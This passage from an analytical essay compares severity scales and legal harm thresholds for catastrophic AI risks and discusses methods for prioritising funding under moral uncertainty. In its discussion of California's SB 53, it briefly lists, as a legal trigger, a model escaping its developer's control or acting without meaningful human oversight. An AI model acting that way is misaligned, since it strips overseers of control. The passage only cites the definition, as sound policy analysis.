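Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also say small changes to the descriptions could move some risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe. They think fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study.

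The researchers used a shared severity scale because they needed to compare 24 risks that cause very different harms. A scale based only on deaths would have left out harms to democracy and privacy, and without a shared scale each expert would have used "severe" in their own way. The researchers adapted the best existing scales they could find, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the researcher Simon Mylius. The need for comparison is a reasonable argument for having a scale but a weaker one for averaging the answers, since the same answers could have been collected without numbering the levels.

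The scale worked worst for AI welfare, the risk that AI systems could be harmed. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column to AI systems. Many found this difficult, and some weren't sure whether the question was about harm to AI systems or to people. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that the risk is unimportant.

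Describing the harm better would not have been enough. One expert was almost certain that AI suffering was not a risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Suppose someone with this view gives a 99.999% chance to level 1 and a 0.001% chance to level 5. The mean is 1.00004, whether the suffering would be a little worse than a million deaths or a billion times worse.

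### Six levels based on deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes a second scale, which deliberately equates amounts of different harms. The scale is part of a method borrowed from the nuclear and aerospace industries, in which assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of each possible accident. The researchers started with deaths and then looked for equally severe amounts of other harms. The table gives the minimum for each level.

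| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

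At most levels, one death equals $10 million in damage or about 300 people out of work for a year. The damage threshold for level 4 and the unemployment threshold for level 5 look like misprints, because these rates would put them at $400 billion and about a billion people. Level 6 would start at $5,000 trillion in damage, more than 40 years of world output, so the researchers may have chosen a lower figure because nobody could lose that much.

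The rate for unemployment is a value judgement that can be checked against other measures. If a death takes away 40 years of life and 300 years without work count as one death, a year without work is as bad as losing 40 ÷ 300 = 0.133 years of life, or about seven weeks. Some people would put the figure higher or lower, but it is definite enough to dispute. The Delphi scale includes no explicit claim of this kind.

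The death thresholds come from multiplying successive members of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first three are 21, 21 × 34 = 714, and 714 × 55 = 39,270, and the rest continue the pattern, with rounding. The researchers chose this pattern because harm from AI can spread quickly through society, and they picked a starting point that gave practical levels. The pattern sets the boundaries between levels but does not affect how many dollars equal a death.

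This scale separates extinction from smaller disasters much better than the Delphi scale does. The deaths of 8 billion people are 16 times the minimum for level 6, but 8,000 times the minimum for the Delphi scale's top level. It also separates oppression from a loss of human control, with "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" as an example of level 5 and an AI system that permanently disempowers humanity as an example of level 6. If the first example describes the Oppression scenario, that scenario is as bad as 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, and extinction is at least 16 times worse. But the paper gives no argument for putting oppression in level 5. Other placements are just as debatable, such as putting Brexit in the same level as the Iraq War.

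Assessors then combine severity with likelihood to get a risk level from 0 to 9, which loses information again. An event with at least a 1 in 10 chance of killing 40,000 people gets an 8, and so does one with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 500 million. At those minimum probabilities, the expected deaths are 4,000 for the first and 500,000 for the second. A funder who used only the final score would treat the two risks as equal, though the second has 125 times as many expected deaths.

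### Thresholds in state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and is based on the idea of "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to either of two results:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
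- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per casualty. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people and the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million per casualty.

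New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amended version, signed in March 2026, copied California's definition. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so a stock market crash of any size would not meet the threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

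Both definitions count a serious injury the same as a death. They also make no distinctions above the threshold, so the deaths of 8 billion people fall into the same category as 51 serious injuries.

### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company handles capabilities that could cause "severe harm". The April 2025 version defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both phrases are vague, but if they mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the definition treats one death or grave injury as equivalent to $100 million in damage.

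Google DeepMind's safety argument for one of its models also used the term "severe harm". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not find the company's definition, so they made their own from New York's law and a British government scale. Their threshold was more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Unlike the state laws, this definition treats a death as worse than an injury, implying about $10 million per death and at most $1 million per casualty.

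The table compares the rates, from lowest to highest.

| Scale or threshold | Harm to people | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, top of level 4 | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, bottom of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, top of level 3 | 99 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
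| Wisakanto and colleagues, most levels | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| Original RAISE Act and earlier draft of SB 53 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

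The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest. The words for severity also differ. An AI-assisted attack that killed 51 people would be catastrophic under Californian law, "substantial" on the Delphi scale and "tragic" on the six-level scale, but below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Two organisations that both say a model poses no catastrophic or severe risk may therefore be making very different claims.

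### Harms with no threshold

All these thresholds measure harm in casualties and money. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that people might tolerate quite different risks if they measured quality of life instead of lives lost. Three of the four scenarios mainly concern quality of life, and the state laws cover them poorly.

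Nobody dies in the Oppression scenario and it need not involve property damage, so it would not meet either threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A federal government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could therefore be exempt if it changed the law first. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no measure of lost freedom either.

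The Suffering scenario would not count if the victims were digital minds, because the laws count only injuries to people. The Diffuse-harm scenario would not count either, even though it could cost people far more than $1 billion in total, because the harm would come from millions of separate uses of AI rather than a single incident. Much of that harm, such as lost trust or privacy, would also be hard to describe as property damage.

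### Do the thresholds claim that these harms are equal?

A lawmaker could object to all of these exchange rates. A threshold determines when a duty begins, and two events can trigger the same duty without being equally bad. For example, a hospital might tell nurses to call a doctor if a patient has a very high temperature or chest pain, without implying that one is as bad as the other.

This objection fits SB 53 well. When a model could pose a catastrophic risk, large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They don't have to choose between preventing deaths and preventing financial losses. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says that nothing sets a standard a model must meet before release. New York's original law prohibited companies from releasing a model that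 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped the ban.

Some thresholds in the laws also make little sense as judgements of severity. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model if it injures one person, although the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people. Lawmakers presumably want to hear about a loss of control early because it could lead to something worse. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 as part of a wider effort to match California, so the change is poor evidence that its lawmakers had come to see the same harm as more severe.

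If a law requires a report for $1 billion in damage, a lawmaker who cared only about severity would also require one for any number of deaths that is about as bad. There can be good reasons to depart from this. Insurance can repay a financial loss but cannot reverse a death, and deaths are easier to count than economic damage. A lawmaker who chose a rate of $20 million per death for such reasons could explain them, so dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold is a useful way to check whether anyone considered the rate.

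The objection does not apply to the Delphi averages or the risk levels from 0 to 9. Both rank risks by putting different harms on one scale, so they depend on the harms in each level being roughly equal. Even if thresholds exist only to trigger duties, omitting a harm still matters, because a harm without a threshold triggers no duties, however bad it is. Developers could meet every requirement in SB 53 without assessing whether their models would help someone build a permanent dictatorship.

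## Choosing what to work on when the ranking is incomplete

Funders have to spend their money even though nobody can tell them exactly how much worse one catastrophe is than another. A range of reasonable exchange rates can still narrow the choice. Let r be the badness of oppression relative to extinction, so that r = 2 means oppression is twice as bad. Suppose a foundation finds every value of r from 0.3 to 3 reasonable, and can afford one of four programmes:

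| Programme | Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Cut in oppression risk (percentage points) | Score at r = 0.3 | Score at r = 1 | Score at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 7.8 | 12 | 24 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 8 | 16 |

A cut of 0.01 points in extinction risk scores 1, and the same cut in oppression risk scores r. A therefore scores 10, B scores 10r, and C scores 6 + 6r. A is best when r is below 0.67, B is best when r is above 1.5, and C is best in between.

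### Options that lose at every exchange rate

The foundation can reject D without knowing r, because C does 50% more than D against both risks. C therefore dominates D, meaning that C is better at every reasonable value of r. Even someone who thinks that extinction and oppression can't be ranked has no good reason to fund D instead of C.

A more general rule, maximality, permits any option that no single rival beats at every reasonable r, so it permits A, B and C. The economist Amartya Sen called this kind of choice "maximization", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He contrasted it with optimization, which requires choosing an option at least as good as all the others. A foundation that insisted on optimization could not justify any of the four programmes.

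Maximality can permit too many options. If C were not available, it would permit D, because A beats D only when r is below 1.5 and B beats D only when r is above 0.67. Yet at least one of A and B is better than D at every value of r. If the foundation can divide its money and the benefits are proportional to spending, giving half to A and half to B would cut each risk by 0.05 points, which is better than D at every value of r. The foundation should therefore compare mixtures of programmes as well as single ones.

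A director who prefers A because a friend runs it can also fully justify that choice under the rule. To exclude more options, the foundation has to narrow the range of r or adopt another rule.

### When the unit decides the answer

One such rule is minimax regret. A programme's regret at a given r is how far it falls short of the best programme at that r, and the foundation chooses the programme whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives the largest regrets in two units. The first is the one used so far. In the second, a cut of 0.01 points in oppression risk counts as 1, and the same cut in extinction risk counts as 1/r.

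| Programme | Largest regret, extinction as the unit | Largest regret, oppression as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6.7 |
| B | 7 | 23.3 |
| C | 6 | 7.3 |
| D | 14 | 16 |

The foundation should choose C if it measures regret in units of extinction and A if it measures regret in units of oppression, even though the programmes and the range of r are the same. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the range, since C would have the smallest regret in both units if the range started at one-third instead of 0.3.

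Averaging over the possible exchange rates has the same problem. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 3. With extinction as the unit, B has the highest expected score, at 16.5, followed by C at 15.9 and A at 10. With oppression as the unit, A has the highest, at 18.3, followed by C at 17 and B at 10. The order changes because the average of r is 1.65, which makes oppression look worse than extinction, while the average of 1/r is 1.83, which makes extinction look worse.

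The two-envelopes problem for moral weights takes its name from a puzzle in which a similar average seems to show that a person holding one of two envelopes of money should always swap it for the other. Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* describes someone who can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. An elephant's pain has a 50% chance of mattering as much as a human's and a 50% chance of mattering a quarter as much, because an elephant has fewer neurons (an outdated estimate). If the value of helping the human is set at 1, helping the elephants is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average. But if the value of helping the elephants is set at 1, helping the human is worth 1.25 on average.

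The problem has a solution when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose the foundation has settled how bad extinction is, and is unsure of r only because it doesn't know how long the regime would last. Then extinction is the right unit, and B is the best choice. If the foundation has instead settled how bad the regime is but doesn't know how many future people extinction would prevent from living, oppression is the right unit and A is best. But if 0.3 and 3 come from different moral theories, nothing determines which harm to use as the unit. As Reducing Suffering points out, multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but it can change which option has the highest average across theories.

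Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, described the same problem in 2018 when it compared work for humans with work for chickens. Suppose it gave at least a 10% chance to the view that a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human. With human welfare as the unit, a chicken would then be worth at least 0.1% of a human on average. The funder estimated that campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar, so most of the money might go to chickens. If it used chicken welfare as the unit instead, all the money would go to humans given even a modest chance that humans matter astronomically more.

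Human experience is a reasonable unit for comparing the suffering of humans and chickens, but it doesn't help us decide whether to work on preventing extinction or oppression, since humans are the victims of both. Some people consider it the natural unit because we understand every creature's suffering by comparing it with our own.

A foundation could avoid choosing a unit by expressing each programme's score as a percentage of the best available score, since these percentages are the same in both units. Over the whole range of r, C achieves at least 78% of the best score, while A can fall to 33% and B to 30%. This supports C as a cautious choice, but a foundation that is nearly sure r is close to 3 would have little reason to be so cautious.

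### Trading down in circles

Critics of incomplete rankings say that someone with such a ranking can make a series of acceptable choices and end up worse off. Philosophers call this a value pump. Suppose the foundation is about to fund A, and someone offers it a weaker version of B that cuts oppression risk by 0.09 points. Neither programme is better at every r, so the foundation may switch. Someone then offers it a weaker version of A that cuts extinction risk by 0.09 points, and it may switch again. It now has a worse version of the programme it started with, and would pay a fee to get the original back. If this kept happening, the fees would use up its budget.

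The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three replies. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing, because some options, such as a career, are valuable only to someone who sticks with them. John Broome thinks that a person who prefers law to music has also decided against any worse career in music. They may change their mind later, as long as they reject that decision, and ending up worse off is not always irrational. Ruth Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to stay with one by committing to it.

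Hsieh's point applies well to AI safety, since a research team that changes its subject every year will achieve little. A foundation can also protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But its decisions will then depend on its history, so two foundations with the same values and the same offers might have to choose differently.

### Should you take the sugar?

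The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a harder problem in 2010. Imagine two projects whose effects depend on whether governments sign a treaty, which is as likely as not:

| Project | If governments sign | If they don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| X | Extinction risk falls by 0.101 points | Oppression risk falls by 0.101 points |
| Y | Oppression risk falls by 0.100 points | Extinction risk falls by 0.100 points |

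Both projects offer an even chance of each kind of benefit, but X's benefits are slightly larger. Hare calls this small improvement "sugar" and argues that we should take it, so the foundation should choose X. Yet whether or not governments sign, X's outcome is not better than Y's, because a tiny improvement doesn't settle which of two unranked benefits is greater. The foundation knows this in advance, so it is hard to explain why X is the better choice. Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening and still disagree about them.

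A foundation that works with a range of exchange rates has a strong case for X, because X's expected score is 1% higher than Y's at every value of r. X therefore dominates Y in the same way that C dominates D. Someone who denies that there are any exchange rates, even rough ones, can't make this argument. They would have to say that a better chance of everything they value is reason enough to prefer X, or accept that they have no reason to prefer it.

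### Weighing theories by their stakes

A foundation's staff and donors may hold different moral theories, or its director may find several plausible. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares ways of deciding what to do in this situation. In one example, Kira is choosing dinner. The theory she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare, so if she follows it, she will order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the dish she thinks most likely to be permissible, she will order linguine with clams, at 50%. But lentil curry may be the wisest choice, because eating animals is gravely wrong under some of her theories, while under the theory that favours pork, the curry is only a slightly less pleasant meal.

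The rule of acting on the moral theory one finds most likely is easy to manipulate. Suppose a person is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism. If someone divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the most likely theory.

One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person assigns a credence to each moral theory (how likely they think it is to be true) and scores how good each option is according to each theory. They then choose the option with the highest expected score, treating the credences as probabilities. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach at book length. However, the scores need a common unit, so the two-envelopes problem applies. The method can also give too much influence to extreme theories. Someone who thinks there is a tiny chance that killing an insect is as bad as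 killing a person might have to organise their whole life around not killing insects.

One attempted solution is to give every theory equal influence by scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. If the foundation considers r = 0.3 and r = 3 equally likely, C then has an average score of 0.69, and A and B each have 0.50. Now suppose someone proposes programme E, which puts all AI development under one government. It cuts extinction risk by 0.10 points but raises oppression risk by 0.20 points. E is worse than A at every r, so nobody should choose it. But E is so bad when r = 3 that including it moves the other programmes' scores on that theory much closer together. A's average rises to 0.88 and C's only to 0.81, so a supporter of A could get it funded just by proposing E.

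Newberry and Ord report that researchers consider it more promising to scale each theory by its variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. If the foundation calculates the variance from only the programmes on its list, A still overtakes C when E is added.

### Swing weighting

Multi-criteria analysis, which governments use for decisions with several aims, protects better against this trick. Decision-makers list what they care about and score every option on each criterion from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Among the original four programmes, A scores 100 on extinction and 0 on oppression, B scores the reverse, C scores 60 on both, and D scores 40 on both.

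Next they choose weights by comparing swings, meaning the improvement from the worst option to the best on each criterion. They ask whether cutting extinction risk by 0.10 points matters more than cutting oppression risk by 0.10 points, rather than whether extinction matters more than oppression in general. The more important swing gets a weight of 100, and the other gets a weight in proportion. If the weights are 100 for extinction and 60 for oppression, A scores (100 × 100 + 60 × 0) ÷ 160 = 62.5 and C scores 60. These weights imply that r is 0.6, and A is the best programme at that value.

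Adding E triples the swing in oppression risk, which now runs from a rise of 0.20 points to a cut of 0.10. The weight on oppression should therefore triple too. Suppose the two weights started equal, so that r is 1 and C is best. C still wins, by 80 to 75, if the foundation triples the weight on oppression, but A wins by 83 to 73 if the weight is left unchanged. The method works only if people reconsider the weights whenever the list of options changes.

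People can also manipulate the criteria. Someone who wants oppression to count for more can list surveillance, censorship and cancelled elections as separate criteria, even though they overlap.

Boot's deeper objection is that incommensurable values have no determinate weights for anyone to discover. Sen had written that incommensurability need not cause difficulty when "our priorities or weights over these values are clear enough". Boot replies that finding the right weights is the difficulty. If Boot is right, a weight of 60 partly reflects a decision by whoever chose it. The foundation can allow for this by trying a range of weights.

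### A parliament of moral theories

Another approach is the moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Minorities therefore always have some bargaining power.

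Suppose 60% of the delegates think r is 0.3 and 40% think it is 3. If everyone votes for their favourite, A has a 60% chance of winning and B a 40% chance. The majority values that gamble at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, less than the 7.8 it would get from C. The minority values it at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, less than the 24 from C. Both groups should therefore agree to vote for C. Each compares the options by its own standard, so nobody has to choose a common unit. The compromise fails once one group holds more than about 70% of the seats, because that group then values the gamble more than C.

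The method still needs credences and a list of options. Delegates can propose new options, but the foundation has to think of C before any delegate can suggest it. If the delegates are real people, they can also bluff. For example, a delegate who secretly likes C could refuse to vote for it until the others offered something more.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users try several voting and bargaining methods. A user chooses worldviews and gives each a number of delegates. Each worldview has settings for whose welfare matters, how much future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, which kinds of value count, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool combines these settings with descriptions of 19 imaginary projects. Each description includes the project's scale, which is how much good the project would do if it succeeded, in the view of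 someone who valued all its effects.

Rethink Priorities based one parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians. With the same delegates, changing the decision method changed where the money went. Following the favourite theory put it into reducing global catastrophic risks. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and two methods based on bargaining or dividing the budget spread the money widely.

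Scale can matter just as much. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats, did poorly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When the researchers multiplied its scale by ten, it won under expected choiceworthiness and bargaining, though not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it chose the default scales partly because they ranked projects in an intuitive order. The results are therefore weak evidence for that order, and a user who wants a particular project to win can raise its scale. The tool is more useful for finding out which assumptions a decision depends on.

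### Dividing the budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) practises worldview diversification. It divides its money among several worldviews and funds the best projects by each one's standards. In 2018 it expected to put at least half of its funds into improving the long-term future and about 10% into straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives several reasons for dividing money among worldviews. The worldviews may have no common scale, each has only a limited number of excellent projects, and experience in several fields makes it easier to change direction later. It says that if one worldview were clearly better, that worldview should get all the money. It also says that Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for dividing the money.

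The four programmes show a danger of keeping the shares separate. A foundation that gives half its money to people worried about extinction and half to people worried about oppression will fund half of A and half of B. That cuts each risk by 0.05 points, while C would have cut each by 0.06 points for the same money. Neither group ranks C first, so it gets no funding unless the two groups cooperate.

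For similar reasons, Open Philanthropy considered letting worldviews make deals. It also proposed that one worldview should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good when another has an exceptional opportunity. In its example, helping caged hens usually does 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the best human charities. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as cost-effective as those charities. Helping the hens would still do more good per dollar by these estimates, but under this principle the funder should pay for the treatment.

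Diversification requires a list of worldviews and a credence in each, and the list is easy to manipulate. Splitting concern for the long-term future into separate worldviews for extinction, oppression and suffering may give it three shares instead of one. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* objects that Open Philanthropy's usual list does not justify its substantial support for global health. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credence in each worldview, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported doing so.

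### Who should set the weights?

All these methods depend on someone's exchange rates or credences, at present mostly those of funders and their staff. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that its main donors would make the final decision on how to divide their money. Rethink Priorities reports that GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages were based 60% on donors' answers, 10% on a staff member's earlier weights, and 30% on years of life lost. The years-of-life-lost component partly stood in for IDinsight's survey in Ghana and Kenya, so people like those the charities help had only an indirect influence on the weights.

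In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the public should have much more say. They think a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group dominates research on existential risk, and that the field's definitions build in unusual values. For example, some definitions count a billion years of peaceful, equal life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe. They want researchers to put policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, whose members would discuss the evidence before deciding.

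They give three reasons. The future of humanity belongs to everyone, so excluding people's values needs a strong justification. Diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than less diverse ones, even when their members are individually less accurate. And voters can stop dangerous plans, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a high-tech utopia.

The argument that diverse groups are more accurate is stronger for predictions than for exchange rates. A diverse group may be better at estimating how likely a dictatorship is to collapse, because that question has a right answer. If the exchange rate r has no single right value, diversity can't bring a group closer to it. The main reason to let the public set r is that the public will have to live with the consequences.

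But future people and digital minds would have to live with them too, and they can't vote. A majority could give their interests very little weight and lose nothing by it. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies, including laws against destroying ecosystems. This is some evidence that ordinary people will protect others once they have thought about an issue. However, climate change also threatens voters and their children, and Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject global risks partly out of self-interest, which gives nobody a reason to protect digital minds.

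Funders don't represent future generations, animals or digital minds either, and a small group of donors can be just as selfish or mistaken as a majority. An assembly could reserve seats for people who speak for these groups, but living humans would still have to decide how many seats to reserve and what the groups would want.

Even an assembly that everyone trusted would need a way to combine its members' answers. Suppose five citizens choose values for r of 0.3, 0.3, 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 1.52, which favours B. If they had instead given the badness of extinction relative to oppression, the average would have been 1.67, which corresponds to an r of 0.6 and favours A. The median is 1 in both cases, which favours C, so it doesn't depend on which ratio the citizens give. But the median can ignore a large minority. If three of the five had chosen 0.3, the median would be 0.3 and the foundation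 would fund A, however bad the other two thought oppression was.
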